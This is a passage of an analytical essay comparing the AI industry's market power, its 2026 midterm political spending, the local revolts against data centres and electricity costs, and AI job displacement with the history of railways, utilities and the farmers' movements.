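| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Similar labs pay very different prices, or a cloud company turns away a rival |
| Electricity | Local utilities, often with exclusive territories | Some data centres get a connection that competitors cannot get at any price |
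| Leading model | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | One lab keeps its lead for years and raises prices |
| Agent | OpenAI, Meta and others | Users cannot take their accounts and history to another agent, and sellers must pay to reach them |

Chips matter most now because competition in models depends on them. The open-weight labs that keep prices down, many of them Chinese, need chips too. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on followers catching up within months. A government created this bottleneck, but American labs would still gain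 from weaker competition.

A bottleneck also lasts longer if its owner's costs are sunk, meaning the owner can't recover them by selling the assets or putting them to another use. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains that power plants and wires are largely sunk costs. The cost of building a railway embankment across Nebraska is sunk too. The money an AI lab spends on training is also sunk, but its chips can run anyone's model, so a competitor could take over its computers if the lab failed. That makes the chips a weaker barrier than track, at least until they are out of date.

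An AI company is an electricity customer, and in that role its position is closer to the farmer's. It can choose where to build, but after that it usually has to deal with one local utility.

AI companies are most likely to gain a railway's kind of control over access to customers through agents. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. If people leave their buying to an agent, shops have to sell to them through it, much as a farm town had to ship its wheat on the one railway. Whether this gives the agent's owner any power depends on how easily users can change agents. Meta's competing agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, so no company controls access to customers this way yet.

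### Favoured customers

The nearest documented equivalent in AI to the railways' secret rebates is early access to the best models. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking in October 2026, only selected users could use it. Labs also give themselves early access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, but rivals without the model would not notice the delay.

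These differences are less harmful than rebates in one respect, because they are public and Hadley thought trade could adjust to public differences. But knowing about the difference might not help a business much if its competitor has had a better model for two months.

Suppliers also own parts of their customers. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon, which sells cloud computing, both invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026. Microsoft, which also sells cloud computing, had invested earlier. Each has a reason to treat OpenAI better than a lab in which it holds no stake. This does not show that OpenAI gets favourable prices, and Goldstein and Salib note that Microsoft does not control OpenAI and has often been in conflict with it. An outsider would struggle to tell, because prices in such contracts are usually private, as railway rebates were.

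Control of an AI lab can also rest with a few people. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that, on Mowshowitz's reading, will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust that the company set up to oversee it. A utility magnate of the 1920s needed layers of holding companies to get control out of proportion to his money. Anthropic gave its founders that kind of control through one class of share, and told investors about it before they bought.

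### Two networks of political money

Most of the industry's election spending came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors, according to official filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports Brockman's contribution as $50 million.

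The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws (pre-emption). Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the network also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules. Earlier industries also preferred whichever level of government suited them. Kolko thought the railways wanted a federal commission to keep the states out, and Insull wanted state commissions to keep the cities out.

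Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Both networks have one arm for each party. Employees of the big AI companies formed a smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and campaigns for tighter rules.

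The railways were not divided over regulation in this way. They fought one another in Washington over subsidies and routes, but none paid for a campaign to regulate railways more strictly. Anthropic's position could be seen as self-interested, since strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. Kolko made a similar argument about the Interstate Commerce Act, and this one fails for the same reason unless someone can show that the rules would protect the company that asked for them.

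Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

AI companies have also cultivated officials directly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Olney, the attorney general who broke the Pullman strike, was on a railway's payroll while he was in office. A job after leaving office is a weaker tie, although officials who expect one may think about it while still in office.

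### What the money bought in November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure in many headlines includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The table shows some of the closest or most expensive contests, with figures from Sataua and from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) by Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending.

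| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
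| Florida 25th district | Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican); Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive success was the defeat of Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an ally. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped raise the issue.

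In South Carolina, Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, used the AI money against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by more than four points. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

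The defeats don't prove that the money backfired. Democrats did well across the country, and groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Some of their candidates would have lost anyway. Separating the effect of the money from the national trend would require comparing similar Republicans with and without AI money, and a handful of close races is too few for that.

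The $79 million is less than OpenAI's adjusted loss on an average day in the third quarter, so money wasn't short. Yet Leading the Future held back as the election approached and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats.

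Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how cryptocurrency groups spend money on safe seats to reward loyal politicians and improve the groups' record of victories, rather than to change who wins. Oakes Ames similarly sold cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the Union Pacific's construction company, to congressmen who mostly supported the railway already, to protect the laws that favoured it. The AI industry first tried to decide elections, which the railways had seldom done, but after a summer of bad publicity it moved towards the railways' method of rewarding friendly politicians. Election results cannot show whether this works, but the new Congress's votes on pre-emption might.

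### Influence without profits

In Richard White's account, the western railways were politically powerful partly because they could not support themselves financially. In an interview with Thompson (2025), *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, White says the government took on the risk of the transcontinental lines and guaranteed the profits of private companies. Thompson points out that private companies have paid for most of the AI build-out, mainly from their own cash, though their borrowing rose sharply in the autumn of 2025. An AI lab therefore needs allies in Congress less than the Union Pacific did.

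White's explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's losses are large, and its president helped fund the biggest political network. But Andreessen and Horowitz together gave twice as much, and they invest in many companies, so one lab's losses can't be the main reason for the spending. Anthropic, which had money coming in, also spent money on politics. Both sides currently want a particular set of rules from Washington, whereas the western railways wanted land and credit.

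That could change if a large lab were unable to meet its computing commitments. Rouhandeh writes that the Trump administration has staked its economic programme on AI, which would make a collapse expensive for the government as well as for investors. Congress doubled the Pacific railways' land grant in 1864 because the promoters could not build with what it had already given them.

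## Is the revolt against data centres a new agrarian backlash?

AI companies need data centres, warehouses of computers that use land, water and a great deal of electricity. Most people have no say over how a lab trains its models, but a county board or town council can refuse to let it build. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) suggests that this is why data centres have become a way to express wider worries about AI. *Trump Can’t Stop the Populist Uprising Against Data Centers* (Lehmann, 2026) compares the protesters with the Populists of the 1890s.

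### From council meetings to a state ban

The early fights were local. In 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed their entire town council after it approved an Amazon data centre. Residents often learned of a project late, because developers had asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, for example, city, county and utility officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year without telling the public (Tran 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*).

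Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes what tends to happen next. Residents start a Facebook group, fill the zoning hearings and demand a moratorium, or temporary ban. If the council refuses, they search land records and utility filings, sue, or try to recall officials, then share what they learned with other towns. By spring 2026 there were 833 such groups in 49 states, about twice as many as a few months before (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

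The 75 projects in that title are those that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which the AI security firm 10a Labs publishes. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next quarter. A delayed project may still go ahead, so cancellations are a stricter measure. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped eleven of them, and developers withdrew the other five.

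Data centres became a statewide issue in Georgia. Voters there elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, which regulates Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company. Republicans had held every seat for almost twenty years, but in 2025 Democrats won two by more than 25 points after campaigning mainly on rising electricity bills.

Public opinion then turned quickly against local data centres. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, asked voters the same question four times in a year. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 43 per cent supported a local data centre in August 2025 and 42 per cent opposed one. A year later three-quarters were opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives a lower figure, 61 per cent in June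 and July, up from 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March. Its respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed one, and a quarter did.

It is less clear how much of this opposition is about AI. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a think tank that is usually friendly to the technology industry, reports that most people would support building data centres for online banking or video streaming, but fewer would support them for training AI models. In the Annenberg surveys, though, opinions of AI hardly changed between spring and summer. Dislike of AI may help explain why opposition to data centres is high, but it can't explain why opposition rose 12 points in four months. The spread of new projects and the publicity about them probably contributed more to that rise.

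In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centres by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, voted for a permanent ban in June, although according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government, the developer had already withdrawn and nobody formally campaigned against the measure. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

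On 14 July, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. It covers those that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In May she had said that she was not considering a flat moratorium, but by October the one she ordered was central to her re-election campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*).

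### What the November elections settled

*Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts spending on television advertisements that mentioned data centres at more than $380 million, nearly five times what the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races. Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Of the 34 governors whose victories the Associated Press had called by publication, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported bans or moratoria.

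The count of governors comes from Data Center Watch, which uses broad categories. The other 20 governors favour regulation or "conditional development", which could describe a governor who would welcome any data centre that covers its own costs. In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) also classified 393 winning candidates for Congress and found that 62 per cent supported regulation and another 16 per cent supported a ban or moratorium at some level of government.

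Voters in thirteen states decided directly on data centres, and chose restrictions in 40 of the 41 local measures. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. These results are weak evidence about the average American town, because a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already care. At least one of the 41, in Emporia, Kansas, was about battery storage, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

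The Associated Press reported after the vote that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, although Brookings had called them a top issue in August. The cost of living was a top issue, and candidates often presented data centres as part of it. But Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the post of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, credits his win to his promise to fight data centres. He said that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water.

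Most of the winners take office in January, so they have only announced plans so far. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, is considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use and win a community's support before building. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements among her conditions. Some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium, but President Trump, who has told communities they should welcome data centres, could veto one.

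In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the Public Service Commission and will have a majority for the first time in about thirty years. Tricia Pridemore, the Republican who gave up that seat to run for Congress, now works for a company that builds data centres (Sanders, 2026, *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*). Peter Hubbard, one of the Democrats, wants to start with hearings on why bills are so high. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* reports that the new majority also plans to challenge the gas plants Georgia Power wants for data centres. A commissioner quoted in 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) says earlier decisions will be harder to undo, particularly those on Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station that went far over budget.

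The industry also responded. Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, warned that places with moratoria would lose tax revenue.

### Who pays for the new power stations?

The utility in the earlier example sold 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year and needed $76 million a year in revenue under Insull's rate formula. Suppose a data centre buys another 200 gigawatt-hours a year. The effect on other customers depends on the cost of supplying the extra electricity.

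| Case | Required revenue | Sales | Average price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $76 million | 1,000 GWh | 7.6 cents |
| Expensive to supply | $100 million | 1,200 GWh | 8.3 cents |
| Cheap to supply | $88 million | 1,200 GWh | 7.3 cents |

The average price stays the same if the data centre adds exactly $15.2 million to the utility's costs, or 7.6 cents for each new kilowatt-hour. If it adds less, existing customers gain because the data centre helps pay for plant they were already paying for. The city's freight helped the farm town in the same way in the earlier railway example, but that railway had spare room on its track. A utility without spare capacity has to build power stations and lines, and new plant often costs more than old.

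The expensive case seems to fit the mid-Atlantic region. Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for the regional grid operator, PJM, attributed $9.3 billion, or 70 per cent of the previous year's rise in electricity costs, to demand from data centres. Tran divides this among the region's households and gets $300 to $400 a year each. That overstates the effect on household bills, because shops, factories and the data centres themselves pay part of the $9.3 billion.

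Some analysts also object that the price depended on PJM's forecasts of supply and demand, which have been wrong before. Customers may therefore be paying now for data centres that nobody will build. This shifts some of the blame from the data centres to the design of the market, but it doesn't reduce the bills. Other things have also raised energy prices, including the war with Iran.

In August, Georgia Power announced a deal to supply an OpenAI data centre in Savannah that will need about 3,200 megawatts, and said the deal would be worth $15 a month to a typical customer. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026) explains that the company means "downward pressure" on bills rather than a cut. A bill that would otherwise have gone up by $20 a month would go up by $5.

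Customers can't check the claim, because Georgia Power blacked out the prices and construction costs in the published contract. It is hard to see how a household could trust the $15 figure without knowing what OpenAI pays. Nineteenth-century shippers had the same difficulty checking railway rebates.

A commission can also keep households from paying the extra costs by charging data centres a separate rate. In the expensive case, the data centre would pay the whole extra $24 million, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone else would still pay 7.6 cents.

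The separate rate protects other customers only while the data centre stays. Suppose half of the $24 million is fuel and other running costs, and the other half is an 8 per cent return on $150 million of new plant. If the data centre closes after five years, the running costs stop, but the utility can still ask for the $12 million return. The remaining customers would then pay 8.8 cents, more than they would have paid with no separate rate and the data centre still open. So a protective rate also needs a long contract or a large deposit.

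States have started to write rules of this kind. South Dakota passed two laws in March 2026 that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs, according to Data Center Watch. New York paired its moratorium with a plan to make developers contribute to grid upgrades, and Oregon legislators have considered a bill to separate the costs of data centres from those of households.

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and OpenAI were among the companies that signed a pledge with the White House to pay for all the new generation and transmission their data centres need. They also agreed to long-term contracts, so that households would not pay if a project failed or a data centre closed early. The pledge isn't binding. Microsoft has separately promised to stop accepting local tax breaks.

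### The Grange and the Facebook groups

Lehmann's comparison with the farmers' revolt is easiest to judge by what each movement opposed, who organised it, how it dealt with political parties and what it wanted.

| | Farmers' movements, 1870s–1890s | Opponents of data centres, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Freight rates on railways that members had to use | Nearby buildings, and their effect on water and electricity bills |
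| Organisers | National farmers' societies with local branches | Hundreds of separate local groups, loosely connected |
| Party ties | Pressure on both parties, then a third party | Supporters and candidates in both parties |
| Demands | Limits on rates, later public ownership | Bans, pauses, disclosure, an end to tax breaks, and full payment for power |

The two revolts differ most in their targets. Farmers needed the railway and wanted it to charge less. Most opponents of a data centre want the company to build it somewhere else, and they lose little if it does, since a chatbot works just as well when its data centre is in another state. In the Annenberg survey, 60 per cent of the heaviest AI users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64 per cent among people who never used AI. Illinois counties without a railway were less keen on railway regulation in 1870 than counties with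 one, whereas Ohio towns without a data centre voted in 2026 to keep them out.

The comparison with the agrarian backlash holds mainly for electricity bills, because households depend on a single utility as farm towns depended on a single railway. Georgia's voters used their utility commission to challenge high bills, much as farmers had hoped to use railway commissions to challenge high freight rates.

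The organisations also differ. The Grange's members shared an occupation, and the later Farmers' Alliance ran cooperatives that gave people a reason to stay when politics went badly. Each group opposing data centres has one aim, and may have no reason to continue once the project it opposes is cancelled. The Stop Data Centers Coalition, a national network that reports more than 500 member organisations, may help some of them last.

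*Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes an unusual alliance of conservative ranchers and farmers with environmental groups against data centres. Building unions, whose members construct the data centres, defend them at council meetings. Bryan had a similar problem in 1896, when many factory workers thought their jobs depended on his opponents.

Lehmann also points out that the Populists wanted the public to own the railways, whereas no political leader now proposes public ownership of AI. The demands of 2026 mostly concern where data centres go and who pays for them. They would not change who owns the AI companies or how much control those companies have over models.

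Zweifel-Keegan thinks a dispute over power lines in Minnesota is a better precedent than the railways. Farmers there objected to high-voltage lines that crossed their land and brought them no benefit. When they concluded that the county and utility commissions had been captured, some, calling themselves "bolt weevils", shot out insulators and toppled towers. The sabotage delayed the lines for years. Opponents of data centres have so far kept to hearings, lawsuits and votes, which have worked much better for them than they did for the farmers.

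### Realignment, absorption or a land-use fight?

The case for realignment starts with Georgia, where Democrats won commission seats in two successive years and, in 2026, every statewide office. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, and several of these states are centres of data-centre construction. The issue could plausibly draw Republican voters away from their party. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, cite a survey in which 53 per cent of conservative Republicans opposed a local data centre, against 44 per cent of moderate ones. Survey researchers writing in TPM argue that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their defeat.

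But Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, with or without data centres nearby, so the right test would compare otherwise similar counties with and without a proposed data centre, as the studies of the 1890s did with railways. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had mixed effects on rural counties' votes. Even a clear effect would be a realignment only if it lasted, which New Hampshire's swing in 1932 did not.

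The evidence that the major parties are absorbing the protest is stronger, because many politicians changed position before anyone had voted. Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, attacked him as "data center David Crowley". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* describes how Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new rules after a Republican challenger accused him of favouring developers. Under pressure from Democrats in Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, promised to end the state's tax break and ordered regulators to protect customers' bills, though reports differ on whether he also imposed a moratorium. Iowa's parties had headed off the Populists in much the same way.

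The parties agree much less about bans. Data Center Watch found that 23 per cent of the Democrats elected to Congress supported a ban or moratorium, compared with 3 per cent of the Republicans. The only Republican among the winning governors who supported one was Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who wants the state's 2027 budget to include a temporary pause. Voters may be moving apart as well. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data centre in a Gallup poll reported in June, 15 points in the Annenberg survey, and 24 points in the TPM researchers' August survey. The three pollsters used different methods, so the apparent trend could be a coincidence.

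Fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, went through a similar change. Alex Beauchamp, who campaigned against it in New York and now campaigns against data centres, recalls that many Republicans were angry about it at first. New York banned it in 2014, but the issue then became partisan, and only five states have a ban today. If the same happens with data centres, opposing them would become another position that Democrats hold and Republicans don't, which would reinforce the present coalitions rather than change them.

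Much of the opposition also looks like an ordinary fight over land. Teirstein and Yoder describe it as a series of separate disputes. Rural conservatives in Box Elder County, Utah, worry about the Great Salt Lake and tax breaks, while voters in left-leaning Monterey Park wanted to protect their air and drinking water. In a Harvard survey from November 2025, people judged data centres much as they judged other large industrial projects, and the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports that expected effects on quality of life mattered more than power prices. That survey predates most of the rise in opposition, but when the TPM researchers asked opponents for their reasons in August 2026, the most common was the environment, at 28 per cent, and 15 per cent mentioned their quality of life.

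This explains the local groups well, and it probably explains why so many succeeded, since American zoning gives neighbours power over what gets built. It is a poor explanation of Georgia's commission elections, because the commission doesn't decide where data centres go and most people who voted will never live near one.

Absorption therefore best describes state politics so far, though incompletely, because few of the promises have become law. The case for a realignment rests on one national election and a few states. It would be much stronger if Democrats kept their November gains among rural voters even after the local projects had been cancelled or built.

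Georgia may provide evidence sooner than most states. Kristin Phillips, who studies the state's utility commission at Emory University, expects its decisions to change at once but warns that customers may not see the difference in their bills for some time. The commissioners who won office because bills were high will have to face the same voters again.

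## Would people who lose from AI have the political leverage that farmers had?

Higher electricity bills cost millions of households a little each, while job losses would cost fewer people much more. The workers most exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or change many of their tasks, are mostly office workers in and around large cities, such as programmers, market analysts and customer service agents. They have little in common with the ranchers who fill zoning hearings, and it is unclear whether they could make government respond as farmers eventually did.

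### Small losses so far

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas varies widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May, but for only 1,265 in October.

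Some companies may be exaggerating AI's role in their layoffs. OpenAI's Sam Altman has accused firms of "AI-washing" layoffs they would have made anyway. Investors can reward the practice, according to Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a study from Tufts University. When the payments company Block announced that it would cut about 40 per cent of its staff in an AI restructuring, its shares rose about 20 per cent. But Goldman's count also leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. Data centres have pushed construction employment 319,000 above its trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

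The clearest sign of harm is in hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier, and there is no such gap among experienced workers.

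Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before the tools spread, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. Among workers of all ages the difference is small. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that, in the year to July 2026, employment grew 0.1 per cent in highly exposed occupations and 1.1 per cent in the least exposed.

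Older workers seem to suffer more after losing a job. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

Forecasts are far larger than the measured losses. Digital Planet's middle estimate is that AI will displace 9.3 million American jobs, about 6 per cent of the total, within two to five years. The range is 2.7 to 19.5 million, and by design it excludes any jobs that AI creates. Goldman expects AI to displace one worker in 11, but mostly in a recession, because companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The bank thinks the present market, with little hiring and little firing, will last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave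 never arrived in 2026*, 2026).

If the layoffs do not come until a recession, voters will struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of the slump. Historians have the same difficulty separating the effects of railways from those of the panic of 1893.

### What automation has done to votes

Industrial robots provide better evidence than AI, because many people have already lost their jobs to them. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labour markets in *Political Machinery* (2018) and found that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 election where employers had adopted more robots, even after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. But fewer than 80,000 votes decided the three states together,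 so many small influences could have changed the result.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Italo Colantone, Piero Stanig and Massimo Anelli, who also worked on the railway study of the People's Party, covers thirteen western European countries from 1999 to 2015. People's current jobs don't fully show how robots affected them, since a car worker who lost his job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, and combined this with how fast each country adopted them. The more exposed people were, the more they supported the radical right.

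Few of those parties promised to do anything about robots. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar et al., 2025) cites evidence that workers blame their insecurity more on trade and immigration than on automation. Farmers could see the railway's name on the freight bill, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether the cause is a language model, a weak economy or a stronger applicant.

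Antoniades and colleagues' results for AI point in the opposite direction from the robot studies. They measured the share of job vacancies in each American county that required AI skills. A rise of one standard deviation, or about 0.1 points, was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher in 2024, which is a surprisingly large effect for such a small rise. They attribute it to moderate voters rewarding the party in the White House for a good local economy, and to the new jobs attracting educated people who lean Democratic. The result also concerns places that gained from AI, so it is weak evidence of how people who lose would vote. If moderates were rewarding the party in power, the same boom could help the Republicans in 2028.

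Other studies compare people in more and less exposed occupations, whether or not they have lost their jobs. The table lists these studies with those of robots and AI vacancies.

| Study | What it measured | Place and period | Association with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey, Berger and Chen | Adoption of robots | United States, 2016 | More support for Trump |
| Anelli, Colantone and Stanig | Personal exposure to robots | Western Europe, 1999–2015 | More support for the radical right |
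| Antoniades and colleagues | Demand for AI skills | United States, 2020–24 | More support for Democrats |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | Occupation's exposure to AI | Western Europe | More support for the mainstream right, less for the left and the populist right |
| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | Overlap between AI patents and an occupation's tasks | 26 European countries, 2016–22 | More support for the radical right |
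| Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?* | Belief that AI will replace one's own job | Britain, United States, Denmark and India, 2026 | No clear link with right-wing or populist voting |

The two European studies of AI exposure reach different conclusions about the populist right. The one covering 26 countries uses surveys from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it can't have measured a reaction to chatbots, and its result may reflect something else about the occupations. According to the 2025 study, exposed workers may be calm because they tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. They were also less keen on redistribution.

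Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 people of working age with DeepMind's support. Many of those who expected AI to replace their own job still thought it would increase the work available in their industry. People who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much more pessimistic, and in Britain they were also more likely to think the political system was rigged. This is a correlation at one point in time, and it may arise because pessimistic people tend to answer both questions negatively.

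Only the robot studies measure votes after automation had displaced workers on a large scale. The other studies look at gains from AI, exposure to it or fear of it, and their findings conflict. Beliefs about AI's risk to jobs may already be dividing by party. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found no partisan gap in how Americans rated the risk of losing their jobs to AI until the end of 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points in early 2026.

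### Farmers' votes and office workers' votes

About two-fifths of American workers were in farming in the 1890s, compared with the 6 per cent whose jobs Digital Planet considers vulnerable to AI. Farmers were also concentrated where votes counted for most. Six western states joined the Union in 1889 and 1890, adding twelve senators. Kansas and South Dakota sent Populists to the Senate in 1891. The Senate passed free-silver bills in 1890 and 1892, but the House stopped both. Senate seats did not always help farmers, because railways had influence in the state legislatures that filled them.

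Farmers got most of their influence from votes and from organisations they had spent decades building. Growing the cities' food gave them less power, because no single farmer could raise the price of wheat by holding back a crop, and foreign growers competed in the same markets. When farmers in Iowa tried to keep food off the market in 1932, the strike collapsed within weeks.

Office workers exposed to AI live in the wrong places to have the leverage that farmers had. Digital Planet expects four in ten of the lost jobs to be in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois, which elect ten of the hundred senators. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) estimates exposure by place from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Its state estimates range only from about 10 per cent, in states such as Nevada and Mississippi, to 17 per cent, so no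 state depends on exposed work as the Dakotas depended on farming. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and many of these, such as Manhattan and San Francisco, are so safely Democratic that neither party needs to compete for them in general elections.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the Tufts study, is more optimistic about their influence. He calls the suburbs where they live the "Wired Belt" and points to swing states, which he estimates have one-sixth of the vulnerable jobs (Angelo 2026, *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*). But the seven usual swing states have 93 of the 538 electoral votes, slightly more than a sixth, so exposed workers are no more common there than elsewhere. They could still decide a close race, as any group of that size could, since Trump won Wisconsin by only about 29,000 votes in 2024.

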